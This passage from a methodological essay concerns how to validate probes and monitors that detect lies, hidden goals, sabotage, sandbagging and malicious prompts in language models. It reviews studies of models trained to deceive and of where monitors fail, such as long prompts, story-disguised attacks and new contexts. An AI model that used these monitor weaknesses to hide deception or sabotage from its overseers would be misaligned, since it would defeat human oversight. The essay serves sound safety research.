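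A narrower claim also needs a boundary that someone can apply without running the monitor, such as "lies about the company's products in English" rather than "contexts similar to those where the probe did well". Drawing the boundary after seeing the results makes any monitor look more consistent. If ten results come from a single bell curve, dropping the two worst reduces the estimated standard deviation by about a fifth and raises the mean by about a third of τ. For a monitor with the spread that Natarajan and colleagues reported, that would add about 0.05 to the mean AUROC without improving the monitor.

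Contexts outside the boundary still exist, so the developer has to cover them with another monitor or keep the model out of them.

### Rebuilding with more data

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tried to build a better probe. They collected 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model should be able to identify as false. About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, to which the researchers added a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and an honest or dishonest reply. They trained several types of probe on these transcripts. The largest is a small neural network that combines information from six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange.

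They tested the probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in half the runs, a hidden second task that the user had not asked for. After each action, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not request, and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes". Over 14 scenarios from the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the probes' best AUROC was 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions.

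Those 14 scenarios come from a benchmark of 26. The researchers left out the other 12 because it was hard to label individual steps as part of the hidden task, so the 14 are not a random sample. The result therefore supports claims about sabotage with identifiable steps.

The error bars also leave out variation between scenarios, because the researchers calculated them by resampling episodes (individual runs of an agent) from the same 14 scenarios. Suppose the probe's lead over the text monitor varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of three points. This variation alone would give the average lead over 14 scenarios a standard error of 0.8 points, nearly as large as the one-point lead itself.

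Results varied much more when Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues. For each model, the table gives the AUROC of the largest type of probe and its recall when the threshold is set to flag at most 2% of that model's honest answers.

| Hidden behaviour | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes a cloud provider to business customers | 0.997 | 94% |
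| Deflects requests that would harm animals | 0.935 | 50% |
| Gives Anthropic researchers uncritical praise | 0.913 | 42% |
| Makes up citations | 0.913 | 37% |
| Favours itself in comparisons with other AI models | 0.904 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.830 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.806 | 48% |
| Does badly at mathematics in English | 0.626 | 5% |

The median recall is 40%. Applying the log-odds method to the AUROCs gives a τ of about 1.5 and a 95% prediction interval from about 0.2 to nearly 1 for another hidden goal. This estimate depends heavily on the top result, which comes from the one model the researchers trained themselves. Without it, the interval is 0.50 to 0.98. Either way, the data are compatible with a probe that does no better than guessing on the next model. The researchers also trained a new probe for each model, so these figures describe their training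 method rather than a single finished monitor.

They argue that the worst result may be partly a problem with the label, since the model might not believe it has the goal when nothing in the conversation involves mathematics. When they put an example of the model's bad mathematics earlier in the conversation, AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The explanation is reasonable, but they found it after seeing the failure. It also does not help a developer who needs to question a model without knowing which behaviour to bring out first.

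### What the extra data and size achieved

On the seven models that both teams tested, the new probe's median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues' best probe. (For these figures, the researchers kept the model's written reasoning in the transcript and added no follow-up question. For the table above, they removed the reasoning and asked whether the model had responded truthfully.) Hollinsworth and colleagues' simple linear probes, trained on the same new data, had medians between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. Compared with the best of these linear probes, the larger probe accounts for a little under half of the improvement. The rest came from the training data and other differences between the studies, whose effects the researchers did not separate.

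A much simpler method did equally well on the eight hidden goals, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the largest probe. The method asks the model whether it responded truthfully and compares the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying a lie. A developer should compare a rebuilt monitor with this kind of baseline before concluding that the monitor is worth its extra complexity.

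More training data improved the average result on SHADE-Arena, with no clear sign of levelling off. More variety made little difference to the average: with the total fixed at 39,000 transcripts, using 28 families instead of 14 changed the mean AUROC by at most 0.005. The families may overlap a lot, since most add a follow-up question in a similar way. The main reason to want more variety is to reduce the spread between scenarios, and the mean does not show whether that happened.

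Ying and colleagues likewise found that a probe trained on all their datasets did well on every one, including on sycophantic lies. They tested it by cross-validation within those datasets, so the probe had already seen examples of each kind of lie. They recommend making the training data as varied as possible but warn that coverage is "never guaranteed".

A rebuilt probe can also need a new threshold for each subject model. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, a hint pushed models to change their answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers set thresholds to flag 5% of honest transcripts held out from their collection. On most of the models, the largest probe then flagged 0% to 7% of honest answers. On the two models with the fewest active parameters, that probe and one other type flagged 20% to 97% of them.

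### Repairing a probe without new data

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to improve transfer by restricting a probe to a few directions in the model's activations. They trained the probe on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on other datasets. They first found the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most, then used labelled test data to find a few directions on which the probe would transfer well. They still fitted the probe's weights on the role-playing data alone. With 8 to 15 directions, AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on one insider-trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging.

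They describe this as an upper limit because a developer would not have labelled data from the new context. For a fairer test, they had a language model read the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each direction and judge whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated directions closed 78% of the gap on the insider-trading dataset but only 25% on sandbagging. A third dataset left little room for improvement. The method looks useful, but two informative datasets on one model are too few to tell how often it will work.

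### How Google DeepMind repaired its Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues wanted probes that work on cyberattack requests buried in very long prompts, where simple probes fail. They compared many probe designs on nine test sets, and no design was best on all nine. The table gives error rates for five of the designs.

| Design | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
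|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99% | 0.5% | 48% |
| Attention (learned weights for tokens) | 88% | 0% | 43% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 36% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, 20 sets of weights | 0% | 82% | 39% |
| Selected probe (highest-scoring short passage) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42% |

Training on long prompts solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe did nearly as well on long prompts after training only on short ones. It uses the score of the highest-scoring short passage, so thousands of harmless tokens cannot dilute the effect of a few harmful ones. A design that used the highest-scoring single tokens instead caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. A developer who retested only the attacks that the old probe had missed would not have seen these false positives.

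The selected probe did only slightly better than the linear one on attacks disguised as stories, so the repair fixed one kind of context and left another almost unchanged. Kramár and colleagues found that the selected probe beat the simpler designs in more than 99% of statistical resamples. These resamples varied the random seeds used in training but kept the same nine test sets, so, like Hollinsworth and colleagues' intervals, they do not measure how the designs would compare on a new test set.

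The team also combined probes with a language model. The combined system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. The language model classifies the prompts in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. The probe and Flash have different weaknesses. Flash missed 21% of the attacks disguised as stories, half as many as the selected probe, but it missed 6% of the long attacks, twice as many as the probe.

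A fallback of this kind helps only when the probe is uncertain. If an unfamiliar context pushes the scores of bad cases below the lower threshold, the system lets them through without sending them to the language model. A new context can also push many harmless prompts into the middle band, which takes more compute. For each context, a developer should measure the share of cases sent to the language model and the share of bad cases that the probe clears by itself. After deployment, sending a small random sample of cleared prompts to the language model would help reveal bad cases that the probe missed.

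### Testing again on fresh contexts

Once a developer has used a context to choose a repair, that context can no longer provide an unbiased test of the monitor. Suppose a developer tries ten repairs that are useless on average, each of which moves AUROC up or down by about 0.10 from one context to another. Over ten contexts, the best of the ten repairs would appear to raise mean AUROC by about 0.05. That is more than the gain Natarajan and colleagues found from choosing a single better probe.

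Explanations and narrower claims also need testing on new contexts. A feature found by searching the first ten contexts should predict results in new ones. A claim narrowed to the kinds of context where the monitor did well should be tested on new contexts of those kinds. After the monitor is rebuilt, the new contexts should include the kind where it failed before, to check the repair, and the kinds where it did well, to check that the repair hasn't made it worse there.

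The simplest way to keep this possible is to set contexts aside before the first test. A developer with 60 contexts could use 31 for building and diagnosis and leave 29 untouched. If the finished monitor stays above its floor in all 29, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 10% of contexts. If it fails in one and the developer repairs it again, those 29 contexts become part of the diagnosis, and the next test needs 29 new ones.

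Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee even when every test uses fresh contexts. A monitor that fails in 10% of contexts has a 4.7% chance of passing one such test. If the developer makes five attempts and the repairs between them don't improve the monitor, the chance of passing at least once is 21%. A developer who plans for up to five attempts should require 44 clean contexts in each to keep the overall chance below 5%.

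## What many-lab replications in psychology imply for validation claims

Tests of internal monitors usually cover fewer than twenty contexts, too few to show how much performance typically varies or which changes make it vary most. Psychologists have far more data on the same two questions about experimental effects. Since 2014, groups of laboratories have run identical experiments at dozens of sites, and other groups have tested one hypothesis with dozens of different experiments. Effects varied modestly when only the site changed and much more when the experiment changed. This difference affects what a developer can claim after testing a monitor.

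### One experiment at many sites

In a many-lab replication, each laboratory recruits its own participants and runs the same experiment with the same materials, translated where necessary. The organisers publish their plan before collecting data and report the result from every site. Only the place and the people change, so τ measures how much the true effect differs between sites. Psychologists call repeating the same experiment a close replication, whereas a conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different experiment.

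Many of these projects measure effects with Cohen's d, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation within them. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Cohen's d is the same kind of measure as d′, so the earlier probe with an AUROC of 0.95 has a d of 2.33.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and O'Donnell, 2018) describes one of the largest projects, in which researchers repeated 28 published findings across 125 samples, with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. They tested each finding in about half of the samples. Fifteen of the 28 replications gave a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The median d was 0.60 in the original studies and 0.15 in the replications.

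Differences between samples were statistically significant for 11 of the findings, but only one finding had a τ above 0.20, and eight others had a τ of about 0.10. It made little difference whether people took part online or in a laboratory, or whether they came from Western, industrialised and rich societies. Effects varied more from one finding to another than from one sample to another.

These values of τ are larger than they look. Many Labs 2 converted nearly all its results to correlations, as Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020) note in *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size*. For small effects, a correlation is about half the corresponding d, so a τ of 0.10 is about 0.2 in units of d, which is more than the median effect. The highest τ, 0.25, was for a finding about compass directions and social class. Its average correlation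 was 0.20, so if true effects follow a bell curve, the effect is reversed in about 21% of samples.

Olsson-Collentine and colleagues analysed 68 effects from 13 many-lab projects, including Many Labs 2. Forty-eight of them did not vary significantly between sites. Larger effects varied more. Among the 43 effects that could be expressed as d, the correlation between the size of the average effect and τ was 0.77. For the 22 whose average was not significantly different from zero, τ averaged only 0.018.

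The researchers suggest that unreliable measurement could cause this pattern. Suppose the true correlation between two traits is 0.5 everywhere, but measurement error reduces it to 60%, 70% and 80% of its true size at three sites. The sites will find correlations of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. If the true correlation is zero, all three will find zero, however bad their measurements are. Similarly, a probe that performs at chance in every context has a τ of zero, so a low τ is reassuring only if the mean is also good.

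### Different experiments on the same question

Linden and Hönekopp (2020), in *Heterogeneity of Research Results as a New Perspective*, compared 57 close replications with 150 ordinary meta-analyses, which mostly combine conceptual replications. The average τ was 0.09 in the close replications and 0.33 in the meta-analyses. Effects were also larger in the meta-analyses, with an average d of 0.47 against 0.31, but adjusting for this difference reduced the meta-analyses' average τ only to 0.27.

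If we treat these averages as exact, 95% of true effects would lie between 0.13 and 0.49 in a typical close replication, and between −0.18 and 1.12 in a typical meta-analysis. A researcher can therefore be fairly sure that the next close replication will show a small or medium effect, whereas the next study on a typical meta-analysis topic could show anything from a small negative effect to a large positive one.

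Linden and Hönekopp could explain little of the variation between studies. When they divided the studies in 22 large meta-analyses by the strongest usable factor that the original researchers had identified, the average τ fell from 0.37 to 0.33 within the resulting groups. Even the 58 meta-analyses with the narrowest topics and methods had an average τ of 0.29. However, studies in a meta-analysis can differ in their participants, materials and analysis at once, and journals are more likely to publish positive results. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the variation comes from the experiment itself.

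Landy, Jia and colleagues isolated the effect of study design in *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020). They asked 15 research teams to design studies of five hypotheses about moral judgement, negotiation and unconscious attitudes. Up to 13 teams worked on each hypothesis, without knowing how the original researchers had tested it or what they had found. The organisers then randomly assigned participants from one large online pool to the designs, so differences between participants could not explain differences in results.

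For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' studies found significant effects in opposite directions. All five original findings replicated with the original materials, but only two were supported on average across the new designs.

One of the three that failed was the claim that people openly admit to automatic prejudices. Participants again agreed with the original statements, but the average d across all the designs was 0.00. The researchers suspect that phrases such as "I sometimes" and "at times" made the original statements easy to agree with. By contrast, the claim that an extreme opening offer reduces trust in a negotiation had an average d of 0.82.

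Landy and colleagues then repeated the whole project with new participants. The 64 results correlated at 0.92 with the first set, so most of the variation came from the designs rather than chance.

*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) tested whether competition makes people behave less morally. Forty-five teams each designed an experiment, and 18,123 people took part. The average effect was d = −0.09, a slight decline in moral behaviour, and the standard deviation of true effects across designs (τ) was 0.17 when the organisers analysed every experiment in the same way. If the true effects are normally distributed, competition would improve moral behaviour in about three designs out of ten. Other teams had rated the quality of each design before the data came in, and these ratings explained almost none of the variation.

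*Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) brings together projects that each varied only one thing: the participants and place, the design of the experiment, or the statistical analysis. It reports a factor H, by which a study's standard error must be multiplied to account for this variation.

| What changed | Number of estimates | Median H | Median τ (in units of d) |
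|---|---|---|---|
| Participants and place | 70 | 1.08 | 0.06 |
| Experimental design | 11 | 3.36 | 0.23 |
| Statistical analysis | 5 | 4.08 | Not available |

H and I² both depend on sample size, so τ gives a fairer comparison. (The median of 0.06 covers the 46 estimates that used d.) Variances add, so at these medians changing the design contributes about 15 times as much variance as changing the site. But all 11 design estimates come from Landy and colleagues and Huber and colleagues, who tested only six hypotheses between them, and the estimates of τ range from 0.14 to 0.78. There is good evidence that design matters more than site, but the ratio is very uncertain.

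Variation of this kind makes a single successful experiment much less convincing. In an example from Holzmeister and colleagues, 30% of tested hypotheses are true, and an experiment has a 90% chance of detecting a true one. If results do not vary between designs, a significant result has an 88.5% chance of being correct. If H is 2, the chance that the hypothesis holds on average across designs falls to 49.2%.

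### The dispute over variation between sites

Psychologists disagree about how small the differences between sites are, partly because the usual significance test often misses small ones. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues calculated that their 68 tests had, on average, a 43% chance of detecting an I² of 25%, which corresponds to a τ of roughly 0.12 when a typical site has 96 participants. About 39 of the 68 effects would have shown no significant variation if all of them had varied that much, and about 65 if none had varied at all. The actual number was 48, so the tests probably missed variation in some of the effects.

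McShane, Tackett and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research*, argue that many-lab projects can only give a lower bound on variation, because the organisers deliberately keep everything the same. They would assume that effects vary unless there is good evidence that they don't. They cite the first Many Labs project, in which 1,000 people took part online, spread across seven different days. When each day was treated as a separate site, nine of 14 effects showed some variation, and I² averaged 21% across those nine.

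Joe Simmons and Uri Simonsohn dispute this on their blog, Data Colada. I² cannot be negative, so chance alone makes its average positive. When they simulated the data with no real differences between days, the average I² was 24%, slightly higher than the observed figure.

They also ran their own experiment, in which they showed people a rounded shape and a jagged one and asked which of two Dutch names, a girl's and a boy's, suited the rounded shape. The effect varied widely across 50 pairs of names, from a d of 0.71 for Nora and Thijs to −0.05 for Liz and Luca. When they repeated the experiment nearly two years later, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.77. Even if the true effects had not changed, sampling noise would have kept the correlation to about 0.79. The effect therefore depended heavily on the names, but for a given pair it was about as stable as they could have measured.

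Simmons and Simonsohn conclude that researchers should not confuse replicating a result with generalising it. A finding can be reliable under stated conditions without holding under others. Charles Judd and David Kenny, two psychologists whose work they criticised, replied that every replication involves some generalising, since nobody can recreate the exact situation and sample.

Stanley and Doucouliagos, in *What differences in heterogeneity can tell us about research*, accept that exact replications vary little, but point to the gap between the original studies and the Many Labs 2 replications. After they subtracted sampling noise, the typical difference was 0.49 in units of d, which they attribute to selective publication, questionable research practices and unrecorded differences in method. Much of this difference is probably a drop shared across studies rather than random variation,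 because the median effect fell by 0.45. Monitors can have a similar problem if developers choose the datasets, layer or threshold after seeing the results, and the spread between contexts will not reveal it.

In *The Importance of Heterogeneity in Large-Scale Replications*, Goldberg and van der Linden challenge the conclusion that variation between samples does not explain failed replications. Many Labs 2 supports that conclusion for effects that were close to zero overall, because only one of them varied significantly. The objection is stronger for effects that exist. A researcher who tested the compass-direction finding at a single site could easily get a reversed effect, even though the average is positive.

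The dispute is mostly about how close τ is to zero when researchers keep the materials the same. Both sides have provided evidence of wide variation between designs, including the 50 pairs of names.

### What carries over to monitors

Filling one template with new names and details is something like a close replication, while testing a new scenario or a new kind of lie is more like running a new experiment. The limited evidence on monitors roughly fits this comparison. Rewording a question barely changed the median accuracy in Cooney and colleagues' study, though it mattered more for some subject models. A new kind of lie could reverse the scores of Moustafa and colleagues' probe.

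Suppose a developer tests ten rewordings of one scenario and calculates a 95% prediction interval from the results. Suppose also that the standard deviation between scenarios is four times that between rewordings, which is close to the ratio of Holzmeister and colleagues' medians. The interval would contain the result for a new scenario only about 31% of the time, because it is too narrow and is centred on a scenario that may be unusually easy or hard.

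Even for close replications, the median τ of 0.06 is probably too optimistic for monitors. It comes mostly from small effects, and larger effects tend to vary more. A useful monitor needs a large separation between bad and harmless cases. Four effects in the first Many Labs project had an average d between 1.9 and 2.6, similar to the 2.33 of a probe with an AUROC of 0.95. Their τ values were 0.30, 0.36, 0.50 and 0.69, even though every site used the same materials.

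We can apply these values of τ to the earlier bell-curve example, in which recall was 50% at a false-positive rate of 1%. If τ is 0.30, recall is 38% in a context one standard deviation below average and 62% in a context one standard deviation above. If τ is 0.69, recall is 25% and 75% in those contexts. Four effects are too few for a forecast, particularly as three of them come from the same kind of task, in which a number that people have just seen influences their estimates. But they show that a developer can't assume τ is low just because the contexts look alike.

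In Landy and colleagues' crowdsourced project, excluding the 18 designs that independent raters had judged least informative made little difference to the conclusions. If a monitor fails in a context, the developer should not decide afterwards that the context was badly designed and leave it out. The developer should check labels and realism before running the monitor, and keep every context that passes.

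Landy and colleagues also asked other scientists to predict each study's result from its materials. The average predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.71. Much of this accuracy came from knowing which hypotheses were likely to be true, but the scientists also had some success predicting which designs would give larger effects for the same hypothesis. A developer could ask colleagues for similar forecasts before testing a monitor. If they can predict where it will do badly, the contexts are not exchangeable, and whatever the forecasters noticed is a good candidate for a predictor in a regression across contexts.

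### Where the comparison fails

Contexts take much less work to create than psychology experiments. Huber and colleagues needed about 400 participants for each design, while a developer can write a scenario with a language model and score thousands of cases in it. Developers can therefore practically follow McShane and colleagues' advice to vary the methods on purpose. A developer with 12 scenarios, three wordings and two languages could test all 72 combinations and see which factor matters most. However, the sample size for a claim about new scenarios would still be 12, and effectively smaller if one language model wrote them all.

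Developers can also repeat a test exactly. If they run a frozen probe on the same stored text and the same model, the scores will be the same apart from rounding, so there is little room to argue over whether identical studies give different results. Psychologists don't have this option. Landy and colleagues had to recruit new people for their second round, and 21 of the 64 effects were significantly smaller than in the first, for reasons they could not identify.

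An exact repeat is a useful check on the code and the reported figures, as Cooney and colleagues showed by rebuilding an earlier probe, but it provides no evidence about a new context. If the model writes new answers each time, the repeat also measures how much the result depends on the particular answers, but this is still variation within one context.

The third difference makes generalising harder. Simmons and Simonsohn could return after almost two years and find that people still matched names to shapes in the same way. A developer may replace a language model within months, and a probe's weights fit one particular model's activations. A new model is partly like a new group of participants. It is also partly like a new experiment, because it may respond differently to the same prompts. Psychology has no close equivalent, so its values of τ can't be used to predict how well a probe will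 work on the next model.

### How to word a claim

A validation claim should state the population of contexts, the number tested, the mean, the prediction interval for a new context and the worst result. It should also list important conditions the tests did not cover. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues mention a recommendation that psychologists declare such "constraints on generality", including how much variation would make them lose interest in an effect. A developer could similarly decide before testing not to run the monitor alone if the lower end of the prediction interval for recall is below 60%.

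Ideally, people outside the developer's team would design the contexts. Huber and colleagues' procedure is a good one to follow. They received 95 designs and randomly chose 50, of which 45 went ahead, so the experiments were close to a random sample of what researchers in the field would propose. For a monitor, the organisers could give each team a description of the population and the labelling rules, but not the training data or any earlier results. The developer would freeze the monitor before seeing the contexts and agree to publish every result.

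Consider a typical weak claim:

> Our probe detects deception with 96% accuracy.

The claim omits which model the probe reads, what counts as deception and how many contexts the developer tested. The accuracy figure is also hard to interpret without the share of cases that were deceptive, and it may come from a random split of the training datasets.

Now suppose that the developer arranges a better test for the bank assistant described earlier. Twenty outside teams each write one context with 100 lies and 2,000 honest answers. The developer could then make this claim, in which all the figures are invented:

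> The probe flags false statements that version 3 of the model knowingly makes to a bank's customers about the bank's products, in English or Spanish. The developer froze the probe and its threshold, then tested them on 20 contexts, each designed by a different outside team. Recall averaged 79%, with a 95% prediction interval of 45% to 96% for a new context of this kind. The lowest recall was 46%, in Spanish conversations about overdraft fees. The false-positive rate averaged 1.2%, with a 95% prediction interval of 0.2% to 3.9%, and the highest was 3.4%. In every context, the teams prompted the model to lie, so the tests did not cover unprompted lies. They also did not cover other versions of the model, other languages or tasks that involve tools.

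The recall interval comes from a mean log-odds of 1.50 and a τ of 0.80. The same data give a much narrower confidence interval for recall in a typical context, 75% to 87%, which someone planning a single deployment could easily mistake for the range to expect in that deployment. Recall could also fall below the lowest observed value of 46%, since a sample of 20 random contexts can't rule out that up to 14% of all contexts are worse.

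The new claim sounds much weaker than the original, but a bank can act on it. A recall of 45% may be acceptable if employees also review a sample of conversations, but not if the probe is the only safeguard. The bank also knows it needs new tests before it upgrades to version 4 or lets the assistant transfer money.

A developer who has only a few public datasets can still make an accurate claim by limiting it to those datasets. For example, a developer could report that Fomin's training procedure gave recall of 43% to 99% on six datasets of malicious prompts when each was left out of training. Other researchers could check that claim and use it to compare training methods. The prediction interval from those six datasets is so wide that a developer would need many more contexts to claim that the procedure produces probes that detect malicious prompts in general.
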